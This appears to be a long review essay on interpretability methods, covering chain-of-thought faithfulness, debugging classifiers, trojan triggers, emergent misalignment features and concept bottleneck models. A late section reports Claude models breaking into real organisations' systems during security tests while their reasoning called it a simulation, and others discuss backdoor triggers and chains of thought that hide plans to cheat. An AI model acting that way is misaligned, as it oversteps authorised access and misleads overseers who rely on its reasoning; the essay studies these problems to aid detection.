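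Planted hints are also artificial, so it matters whether the same thing happens without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changes part of a prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes. It finds many cases where the chain of thought leaves out important parts of the decision. It also describes earlier work in which models answered "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and also when asked whether Y is greater than X, giving an argument each time.

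Chains of thought seem to be more faithful when the model needs them to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence for this and for "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning to see whether the model follows them, and finds that the difficulty of the task influences whether the text affects the answer. If a model can answer an easy question without writing anything down, the steps it writes may have no effect on an answer it already has.

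Many researchers nevertheless treat a chain of thought as an account of what the model did. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the subject from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 per cent of them, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain of thought being faithful. In medical AI, this was true of 14 out of 35 papers.

### When is an unfaithful reason worth having?

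A reason can support a classifier's answer even if the classifier didn't use it. Such a reason is useful to someone who wants to know whether the answer is right and can check the reason independently. For example, a birdwatcher who reads that a western grebe has red eyes can look at the bird. If its eyes are red, that is evidence for the label. An accurate report about filter 2 would not help the birdwatcher check the label.

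The same is true of a mathematical argument. In an example by Barez and colleagues, a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. The text can't be a full account of how the model got 30, but a reader can spot the mistake, correct it and confirm the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithful reasoning and correct answers, though the final step tended to be less faithful when the model was uncertain of its answer.

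A reason that readers can't check may only make them more confident. Even a true and checkable reason can mislead readers who want to know why the system behaved as it did. Citing the loan applicant's debts, for example, would mislead them if the network had based its decision on the postcode. Barez and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a sign, while the car's written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the text would look for the fault in the wrong place.

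Young cites researchers who argue that a chain of thought can help in monitoring a model for bad behaviour without being fully faithful, and Barez and colleagues also want to keep using it. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, its developers have good reason to investigate, even if the text leaves out much of what happened. A chain of thought that mentions no such plan is much weaker evidence that the model has none, especially on tasks it could do without writing anything down.

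## Which kind of tool finds faults in training and in the finished model?

Inspection has a good record of finding faults in a network's design, training and data. For faults in what a finished network does, the most convincing work has combined inspection with explanations of individual predictions. The evidence therefore only partly supports the usual division, in which inspection is for debugging and explanation is for justifying outputs.

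### Faults that show up in the filters

The best-known example of debugging by inspection is Zeiler and Fergus's (2013) study of AlexNet, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They plotted the first-layer filters, which covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Plots of the weights are no help for the second layer, so they used a method called a deconvnet. It takes one strong activation on a real image, sets the layer's other activations to zero, and runs the network's steps roughly in reverse to reconstruct the pixels that produced it. The resulting pictures contained aliasing, false patterns that come from sampling a fine texture too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the stride, the number of pixels a filter moves at each step.

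They cut the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. Their own copy of AlexNet left the correct label out of its top five answers on 18.1 per cent of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 16.5 per cent for the revised network. The share of images with a wrong first answer fell from 40.5 to 38.4 per cent.

The new filters may not explain all of the improvement, because the revised network also had full connections between some middle layers that AlexNet had split across two graphics processors. Still, the pictures did help Zeiler and Fergus find the fault. A heatmap of one photograph might have shown what the existing filters responded to, but it would hardly have revealed that a whole range of filters was missing.

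Plots made during training also showed that a few first-layer filters had grown so strong that they dominated the rest. Zeiler and Fergus fixed this by shrinking any filter whose weights exceeded a set size. They also found fewer "dead" filters, which detect nothing useful, after they changed the filter size and stride. Many practitioners take noisy first-layer filters as a hint that training stopped too early, though the digit network worked well despite its noisy weight grids.

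A plot of the finished filters doesn't show how they changed during training. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) built *DeepTracker*, a system that records a network's weights and its answers on every validation image throughout training. They used it on a ResNet-50 training on ImageNet with 32 GPUs, and found that two of the 64 first-layer filters never changed, probably because ReLU set their output to zero on essentially every image, so there was no gradient to update their weights.

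The engineers tested this by switching filters off. The network did just as well without the two dead filters, but it mislabelled a few thousand more validation images when they switched off other first-layer filters at random. They removed the dead filters, which made the network faster and reduced the memory it needed. They suspected that the adjustments at the start of training had been too large, but they had not yet tested this by training a network with smaller early adjustments.

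Other oddities in the record revealed nothing useful. Two filters changed a great deal while the network was unusually good at recognising gongs, so the engineers guessed that the filters mattered for gongs, but switching them off made no difference. Some filters kept changing until the end of training, and nobody could explain why. The engineers made one of their more useful discoveries by looking at the photographs the network got wrong, rather than at its weights. They found that it recognised red mushrooms but kept mislabelling white and orange ones.

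### A unit for broken pixels

Inspection can also uncover faults in the training data. One network learned to predict how volunteers in the Galaxy Zoo project answered questions about photographs of galaxies. Its builders looked at the test images that most strongly activated units near the output, and found a unit that responded to black lines across the middle of the picture. Dead pixels in the telescope's camera cause these lines. Volunteers tended to classify the galaxies in such images as "disturbed", probably because the button for that answer showed a similar line, and the network had learned to do the same.

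The fault was in the labels, since the network had been trained to predict what the volunteers would say and was doing so. Sorting the whole test set by one unit's activation put the affected photographs side by side. A heatmap might also have revealed the fault, but only if someone had happened to make one for an affected photograph.

### From a feature to a decision

Finding a feature inside a network doesn't show how much the network relies on it. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to the writing on the car. But when they covered different parts of the photograph with a grey square, the classifier's answer worsened most when the square hid the wheel.

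In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) connected features to decisions in a network that plays the video game CoinRun. The player runs through a randomly generated level, avoiding enemies and circular saws, to reach a coin at the end. From each frame, the network computes a probability for every possible move and estimates its chance of finishing the level. Hilton and colleagues grouped the channels in the third of the network's five convolutional layers into a few features, such as one for coins and one for saws. They then used attribution to score how much each feature raised or lowered the estimate on a given frame.

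The network failed about one level in 200. When Hilton and colleagues went through some of the failures frame by frame, they could usually see what had gone wrong. In one case an enemy briefly blocked the view of a saw, and the network, which has no memory of earlier frames, moved the player into the saw's path. They also found brief errors in the estimate. It once rose from 95 to 98 per cent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the crouching player for a saw.

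These accounts are plausible, but Hilton and colleagues picked the examples and explained them afterwards. They then ran a much better test by editing the weights to stop the network from using one feature. This should have made it run into the corresponding hazard and otherwise play as before. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, broken down by what the player hit.

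| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits did what Hilton and colleagues expected. Enemies can turn around, which may explain the extra collisions with those moving right. When they made the saws invisible in the game itself, the original network hit a saw in 32.2 per cent of levels, far more than the edited network did with visible saws. Their account was therefore incomplete, because the network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

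Even a careful analysis of this kind can miss an important fault. In the original CoinRun game, the coin is always at the end of the level. Coins raised the network's estimate of success, which seems to suggest that it had learned to go after them. The fault became obvious only when other researchers separated the coin from the end of the level, and agents trained on CoinRun headed for the end instead of the coin.

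Debugging can also start from the mistakes. Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, take an image that the network has misclassified and look for the smallest change to the activations in its last hidden layer that would produce the correct answer. If $z$ is those activations, $h$ the output layer and $y$ the correct label, they look for the change $\omega$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(h(z + \omega),\, y\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert \omega \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert \omega \rVert_2$$

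The first term measures the error, and the other two keep the change small and confined to a few neurons. A positive value in $\omega$ means a neuron was not active enough for the correct answer, and a negative value means it was too active. Ju and colleagues compute $\omega$ for every mistake in a class, count which neurons come up most often, and only then make pictures of those neurons.

If a classifier has learned to associate fireboats with jets of water and calls a fountain a fireboat, the method should find that the neuron for water jets was too active. An engineer can then weaken that neuron's connection to "fireboat". This combination is sensible because attribution reduces hundreds of neurons to a few that are worth looking at. The pictures rely on a second model, CLIP, which may add details of its own, although Ju and colleagues hide the areas that don't activate the neuron.

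### Can heatmaps reveal a known fault?

Because success stories don't show how often a method fails, researchers plant a fault in a network and check whether the method reveals it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in the training data, the weights and the test images, and tried a wide range of attribution methods on them. They measured how similar two heatmaps looked on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0.

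| Planted fault | Heatmaps compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All birds on a sky background, all dogs on bamboo | Actual heatmap and one that credits the background | 0.78 to 0.98, so the fault was visible |
| Wrong labels on 10% of training images | Same image, trained with the right and the wrong label | 0.73 to 0.99, so the fault was hard to see |
| Random weights in the upper layers | Before and after | Almost no change for guided backpropagation and similar methods |
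| Pictures of clothes given to a network trained on digits | Digit network and clothing network | Often looked alike, though most methods ranked the pixels very differently |

The heatmaps did well on the backgrounds. The network was using them, since it classified 97 per cent of pictures of empty sky or bamboo as the matching animal. The failure on wrong labels may not mean that the heatmaps were unfaithful, because a network could use the same pixels of a dog to support "dog" or, after training on a wrong label, "bird". But an engineer searching for wrong labels would get little help from them.

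The deconvnet was among the methods whose results barely changed when the upper layers were given random weights. This is a good reason to be careful with deconvnet pictures of an output. It doesn't undermine what Zeiler and Fergus found in AlexNet's second layer, because their pictures of that layer depended only on the first two layers.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed recognition software. The participants saw photographs, the model's answers and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Models with wrong labels got median ratings of 1 or 2, but participants mostly rejected them because the answers were wrong, and hardly used the heatmaps. The model that relied on backgrounds got medians of 2, 2 and 3, depending on the attribution method. Most participants noticed that its heatmaps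 highlighted something unexpected, yet some recommended it anyway. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people who can't judge the answers themselves might rely on heatmaps more.

### A cue that nobody has mentioned

The experiment with the backgrounds was an easy test for heatmaps, because every test image contained the misleading background and the researchers knew what to look for. An engineer usually has neither advantage.

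Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, removed both. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a cue to every training image of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10 per cent.

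Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model ignored it. Clark and colleagues found the same weakness with their watermark. In the dog photographs, the match between the heatmap and the tag's position was 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty models and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues then looked at ordinary images without the tag, which are all that an unsuspecting engineer would have. They conclude that the heatmaps give no warning of the fault. Their numbers are less clear-cut, because for three of the four methods the heatmaps from faulty and sound models did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an engineer rarely has a sound copy of the model to compare with, and a difference in the heatmap of a hand doesn't identify the tag as the problem,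 since the tag isn't in the picture.

They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affected a prediction. In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, only some participants were told about possible misleading cues. The table gives their median ratings, where 5 means they would definitely recommend the model.

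| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations had some effect. People who hadn't been told about the cues rated the faulty model 3 if they saw an explanation and 4 if they didn't. But a 3 means undecided, and the only people who rejected the model were those who used TCAV and knew about the cues. TCAV can test for a hospital tag only if somebody thinks of hospital tags and collects examples, so it works best for confirming a suspicion.

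### Searching for planted triggers

One way around this problem is to have a program create the input that reveals the fault. Casper, Li and colleagues tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) using trojans, which are planted faults that make a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. They put 12 trojans into a ResNet-50 by altering or relabelling a small fraction of its training images. Four had a small patch as the trigger, such as a smiley face that made the network label any photograph "bullfrog". Four had a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four had an ordinary object, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada".

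They first tested 16 attribution methods under favorable conditions, using photographs that already contained the patches. A good heatmap should highlight the patch, so they measured how well each heatmap matched its position. Most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently did better.

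Casper and colleagues next tried nine methods that create or assemble images to reveal the trigger, without access to photographs that contain it. Some used activation maximisation on the output unit or on units inside the network. Others searched for patches that cause the wrong answer when pasted onto a photograph. The researchers showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, and no single method got people above 50 per cent on average. None of the methods worked for the style triggers. The best methods mostly came from research on attacking networks.

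Pictures of units inside the network were less useful than pictures of the output unit, even though Casper and colleagues had chosen, for each trojan, the ten internal units that most increased the wrong answer. They suspect that the network uses many units together to detect a trigger, and that each of those units also responds to irrelevant things. This result is a reason to doubt that people can find faults by looking through pictures of neurons.

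Casper and colleagues conclude that creating images achieves more than attribution while using less information. That seems right, but they scored the heatmaps by position and the created images by people's answers, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The test was also easier than real debugging because the correct answer was always among the options and networks learn trojans unusually strongly. However, one of their methods, which searches a large collection of photographs for pieces that cause a chosen mistake, also found faults that nobody had planted. For example, adding a cat to a picture of an envelope could make another network classify it as a carton.

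### Tracing harmful answers in a language model

Some faults in language models are harder to point to than a patch on a photograph. In emergent misalignment, a model given extra training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as false health information, starts to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects.

OpenAI's researchers investigated this in GPT-4o, a model that doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after the extra training, then steered the model by turning individual features up or down. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the feature best at making the original model misbehave responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by giving it a different character to play.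 The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that other features had become less active, and that turning some of them back up made the model behave better.

This method is inspection, and it found a cause that nobody could have found by reading the training data, which contained only bad advice on one subject. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes two weaknesses of the method: it requires a version of the same model without the fault for comparison, and the features that changed most aren't necessarily the ones that caused the bad answers.

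Dupre la Tour and Mossing's solution was to apply attribution to the features. They gave one misaligned model the same prompts repeatedly until they had 35 pairs of answers, one harmful and one acceptable. For each answer, they scored feature $i$ at each word of the prompt by

$$\delta_i = -\,(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the layer's activations at that word, $\bar{a}$ is their average over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The gradient $g$ measures how changing the activations would affect the model's error on that answer, and this error is large when the answer is improbable. The score is high if the feature was more active than usual and its activity made the answer more probable. The method is gradient times input, with learned features in place of pixels and an average as the baseline. Subtracting each feature's score for the acceptable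 answer from its score for the harmful one shows which features favoured the harmful answer.

They selected the 100 features with the largest differences and tested each one by steering. This set contained more features that could push a model towards or away from misalignment than the set of 100 features whose activations had changed most. They repeated the procedure on a model that sometimes agreed with users when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs of answers, and the same feature, which responded to outraged political writing, came top. Turning it up in a healthy model increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable agreement by 40 per cent.

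Turning a feature up in a healthy model shows only that it can cause the behaviour. Turning it down in the misaligned model, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing also did, is better evidence that it helped cause the behaviour there. The steering tests are essential because the scores are approximate and can be inaccurate when the gradient changes quickly.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four models with public weights. Steering with single features made healthy models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of cases and brought misaligned ones nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web documents from a public training collection for text matching the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Their work therefore traces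 the fault from an answer to a feature, then to a likely source in the data.

### What a model says and what its activations show

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models' prompts described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company helping to run them had left the models connected. Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as Forkast reported. It based this diagnosis on the models' chains of thought, which described the systems as part of the simulation.

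Critics quickly objected. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, one contributor pointed out that a chain of thought can be misleading and asked whether Anthropic had examined the models' activations.

In September, Anthropic published a new assessment and conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the new assessment drew on repeated runs from the original transcripts, tests outside the original context, and an analysis of the models' activations. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

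If the models had simply been misinformed, a better test environment would solve the problem, but recklessness calls for changes to the models. It is hard to say how much the activations contributed to the new diagnosis of recklessness, since anyone who can run a model can repeat a transcript without looking inside. Anthropic found the incidents themselves without inspecting the models' internals. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and a fourth in August among transcripts that the first search had missed.

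### How much of the division of labour is left?

The evidence for inspection is weaker than the case histories suggest, because engineers write up the times when looking at filters helped, and nobody knows how often they looked and found nothing. Researchers have tested attribution on planted faults, where the right answer is known. When Casper and colleagues ran a similar test on pictures of internal units, the pictures also did badly.

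What an engineer already knows about a possible fault may be a better guide to choosing a tool than whether the goal is debugging or justification. If the engineer has a collection of wrong answers, attribution to learned features can narrow down the causes, and editing or steering can test them. If there is only a suspicion, TCAV or a heatmap may help confirm it, provided that the engineer checks whether a sound model gives the same result. Without either, there is no particular prediction to explain with a heatmap, but plots of filters and the top images for each unit can still reveal a dead filter or a broken camera. A fault whose trigger isn't in the data requires tests with new inputs.

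The idea that explanations are for justifying outputs has also become somewhat less appealing. If a heatmap highlights the hospital tag whether or not the model relies on it, the heatmap gives neither a doctor nor an engineer a reason to trust the model.

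## How can explanations be built from the features an image classifier has learned?

Some methods explain a classifier's answer on one image by scoring the learned features that were active, then showing what those features are. This combines information that a heatmap and a picture of a unit each provide only in part. A heatmap may show that the classifier relied on a bird's head without showing whether it responded to the red stripe, the dark eye or the shape of the skull. A picture of a unit may show the red stripe, but it doesn't show whether that unit affected the answer on a given photograph.

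### Attaching pictures to activations

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues built early explanations of this kind for GoogLeNet in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). When the network processes a photograph, each hidden layer produces an activation for every channel at every position in the image. They paired each activation with a picture of what its unit responds to, made by activation maximisation, and sorted the pictures by the size of the activation. In this "semantic dictionary", the list of numbers at one spot on a photograph of a Labrador becomes a list of pictures that suggest a floppy ear, a snout and fur.

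The dictionary shows which features the network detected, but not which ones it used to classify the image. Applying gradient times input to the hidden units instead of the pixels addresses this by scoring each unit's contribution to a class.

Adding the contributions of all channels at each position shows where the evidence was, while adding one channel's contributions across all positions shows how much that detector mattered. A user can then check whether the floppy-ear detector supported "Labrador retriever", which is easier to interpret than the effect of one brown pixel. The same calculation between two hidden layers shows which earlier channels made the floppy-ear detector respond.

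Each sum loses information. The score for a position mixes the ear with any fur detected at the same spot, and the score for a channel leaves out where the ear was. Listing every unit would avoid this, but there are tens of thousands. As a compromise, the researchers used an algorithm to sort the activations into a few groups of channels and positions that are active together. These groups fit only one image, so the user has to interpret a new set for every photograph.

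Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues described their displays as speculative and did not test them on users. They expected attribution to be more trustworthy for features close to the output than for pixels, because fewer and simpler steps separate those features from the output, but they based this mostly on their own experience. The pictures of features may be less reliable than the attributions, because Geirhos and colleagues later found that GoogLeNet processes synthetic images differently from photographs.

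### One bird, one channel at a time

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a way to show where each feature was and what it was in the same explanation. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) starts from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network. CRP adds a filter: at a chosen layer, only the score belonging to a chosen channel continues backwards. If $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ contributed to the weighted sum $z_j$ of unit $j$, then

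$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \, m_j R_j$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to the chosen channel and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a pixel gets 3 points through a channel for red patches and 2 through a channel for dark eyes. An ordinary heatmap gives the pixel 5 points, while CRP produces two heatmaps, one with the 3 and one with the 2. The total of all the scores in a channel's heatmap is that channel's contribution to the answer.

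To show what a channel detects, Achtibat and colleagues pick real photographs in which the channel contributed most to the prediction, and crop them to the parts that mattered. They choose by contribution rather than activation because a channel can be very active on an image without affecting the prediction.

One example is a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted body, which the network identified correctly. The ordinary heatmap highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. This is not very informative, because the heatmaps for almost all birds highlight the head or upper body. It also doesn't show whether the network used the colour, the shape or both.

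CRP then ranks the channels in one hidden layer by their contribution and finds example photographs for each. The examples for channel 10 are all red, so the researchers named it "red spot". Those for channel 187 contain only black or brown eyes, so they named it "black eyes". Channels 210 and 130 respond to dots, and another channel responds to elongated dots and stripes.

The separate heatmaps show the red spot and black eye on the head, the dots on the body and the stripes on the wings. The red-spot channel also responds to a strip of red in the tail feathers, which would be easy to overlook in the ordinary heatmap. The dotted texture is the most important feature when the scores are added up. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, probably because the score for the dots was spread thinly over a large area. The combined explanation is that the network classified the bird as a northern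 flicker mainly because of its dotted plumage, and to a lesser extent because of its red patches, dark eye and striped wings.

Channels that seem interchangeable in pictures can also have opposite effects. In another network, several channels respond to buttons and keys. Two that favour round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while one that favours keyboard keys did the reverse.

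Achtibat and colleagues also tested CRP on people with no particular knowledge of AI. They trained one network to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. Each method had 25 participants.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example photographs | 89.1% | 72.6% |
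| GradCAM heatmap | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients heatmap | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing, but they were the most confident group. CRP got the lowest ratings for clarity, perhaps because it gave people so much to look at. The participants also knew to look for the border, and finding a fault that nobody suspects is harder.

In a second case from the same work, which is closer to that situation, the heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a watermark across the middle. CRP traced this to several channels that respond to white lettering. The researchers then searched for other classes to which one of these channels, number 361, contributed strongly, and found watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, some of them barely visible. The network still recognised the safe after the 20 channels that mattered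 most in that area were switched off, so the watermark had helped but wasn't essential.

### Using fewer features

CRP has to choose among hundreds of channels for every image. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, reduce the number in advance. They record how strongly every filter in the network responds to each training image, then look for a small set of filters whose responses predict each class:

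$$\min_W \lVert X^{\top} W - L^{\top} \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w_j \rVert_1 \le \mu$$

Here $X$ holds the responses, $L$ the correct labels and $w_j$ the weights for class $j$. The limit $\mu$ forces most of the weights to zero.

One method interprets a network by averaging the 100 image patches where a selected filter responds strongly. The average for one filter shows the dark head of a Siamese cat. To explain a prediction, the method multiplies each selected filter's response by its weight for the predicted class and shows heatmaps for the filters with the highest results. Some heatmaps for handwritten digits highlight empty space, such as a gap in a 2 that counts against the digit being a 0.

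The method selected between 46 and 248 filters on four collections of images. Switching them off reduced accuracy more than switching off random filters did, so the network relies on them as a group. The individual scores are less certain, because the weights come from a separate linear model fitted to the correct labels. A filter that is a good sign of a Siamese cat could get a large weight in that model and still have little influence on the network's answer. Oramas and colleagues did not test the explanations on people.

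Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, avoid this problem by making the small linear model part of the network. The last layer of a ResNet-50 computes each class's score as a weighted sum of 2,048 learned features. They keep all the earlier layers and refit the last one with a penalty on its weights $\beta$:

$$\lambda \left( \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \lVert \beta \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \beta \rVert_1 \right)$$

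The second term pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. On ImageNet this left 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.03 to 72.24 per cent. Accuracy fell more on photographs of ten kinds of places, from 83.3 to 77.4 per cent.

Each class's score is now a short sum of exact contributions, without any need for a baseline or an approximation.

Listing the largest weights of the original layer would not have worked as well. When Wong and colleagues restricted the original ImageNet network to its top ten features per class, its accuracy was 58 per cent, and when they removed only those ten, it was still 55 per cent. The sparse version's accuracy was 70 per cent with only its top ten features and 11 per cent without them. A list of ten features therefore accounts for most of what the sparse network does, but leaves out much of what the original did.

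In their test, people saw pictures of five features that the network used for a class, along with the weights, but not the name of the class. They then chose which of three photographs the network would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63 per cent of the time for the sparse network and 36 per cent for the original, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

The sparse layer also helped explain mistakes. Setting a single feature to zero corrected the sparse ImageNet network's answer for over 30 per cent of the images it had got wrong. People agreed 71 per cent of the time that a picture of the top feature behind the wrong answer matched the photograph, compared with 17 per cent for a random feature.

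One drawback is that these explanations describe the refitted network, not the original. However, the original may have the same faults. Wong and colleagues also refitted a text classifier that detects toxic comments, and found that it treated words about identity as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments made the sparse, refitted version accept 74 per cent of them, and the original accepted 62 per cent of the same comments.

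### Predicting through named concepts

All of these methods discover features first and name them afterwards. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with the names. One part of their network, $g$, turns the image into scores for a fixed list of concepts, and another part, $f$, predicts the answer from those scores alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

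For knee X-rays, the list has ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrow joint spaces. For 200 bird species, it has 112, such as wing colour and beak shape. The training images need labels for all the concepts, but new images don't.

The two parts can learn separately, one after the other, or jointly. In joint training, the network minimises its error on the answer plus $\lambda$ times its error on the concepts, so with a small $\lambda$ it can predict the concepts less accurately to improve its answers. On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Its typical error in grading arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 was 0.42, compared with 0.44 for a standard network. On the birds, the standard network got 17.5 per cent wrong, the joint bottleneck 19.9 per cent and the other two versions about 24 per cent.

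A user can also correct the concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change its score and the network will recalculate the grade. In a simulation, replacing just two concept scores with the correct values reduced the error on the X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When Koh and colleagues instead predicted the bird concepts from the activations of a standard network that had already been trained, they got 9 per cent of them wrong, against 3 per cent for the bottleneck.

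Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, so an explanation based on them can be incomplete even when the answer depends on nothing else. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using only images of other digits. A second network then used only these two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. The correct answer to both the 4 and 5 questions was always no, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

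This is possible because each score is a probability that varies with how close an image is to counting as a 4 or a 5. A 9 might score slightly higher than a 0 on "is it a 4?", and the second network can use the difference. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines this leakage as the amount by which the scores $\hat{c}$ reduce uncertainty about the answer $y$ once the yes-or-no values $c$ are known:

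$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Researchers have tried many ways to prevent leakage. Training the concept part first, without using the final task, doesn't work, since the digit experiment did that and still had leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit for whatever the list of concepts had missed, but it didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and the named units continued to carry information about it. Making the concept scores uncorrelated also failed, because two uncorrelated scores can still contain information about each other. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes the fine differences, but enough yes-or-no concepts, even meaningless ones, can capture a good deal about an image.

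Other researchers replaced each score with a longer list of numbers, which improves accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that this tends to make leakage worse. The design in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) looks more promising. The paper reports no sign of leakage in two tests. One of them shuffles the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if the network relies on what they mean. An older model that doesn't need human concept labels leaked strongly.

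*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a bottleneck with very little leakage identified 48 per cent of birds correctly. A network with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units identified 73 per cent. Because its training also rewarded correct answers when the true concept values replaced its own, this network still responded well to corrections. For each species, its five largest weights were nearly the same as those of the low-leakage bottleneck.

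This is a strong case for using the leaky network to identify birds. But its list of 22 concepts is an incomplete explanation of its predictions, since it can't account for the extra 25 percentage points. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a strict network with missing concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. The second point seems wrong if the strict network uses only yes-or-no values, because then only the listed concepts can affect its predictions, even though those predictions are worse.

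Even a complete list of concepts leaves the user to work out why they support the answer. Doran and colleagues worry that people with different background knowledge will find different reasons in the same list. They propose, but did not build, a reasoning engine that looks up the concepts in a database of facts about the subject and deduces how they lead to the output. For the flicker, it might combine "dots", "red spot" and a stored description of the species. If the engine only receives the concepts after the classifier has decided, its argument is only a justification. In a bottleneck model, the engine could replace $f$ and make the prediction itself, so its argument would be the actual reason for the prediction.

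### Should anyone explain an opaque model?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining opaque models is the wrong approach to high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine and criminal justice. Rudin mainly uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

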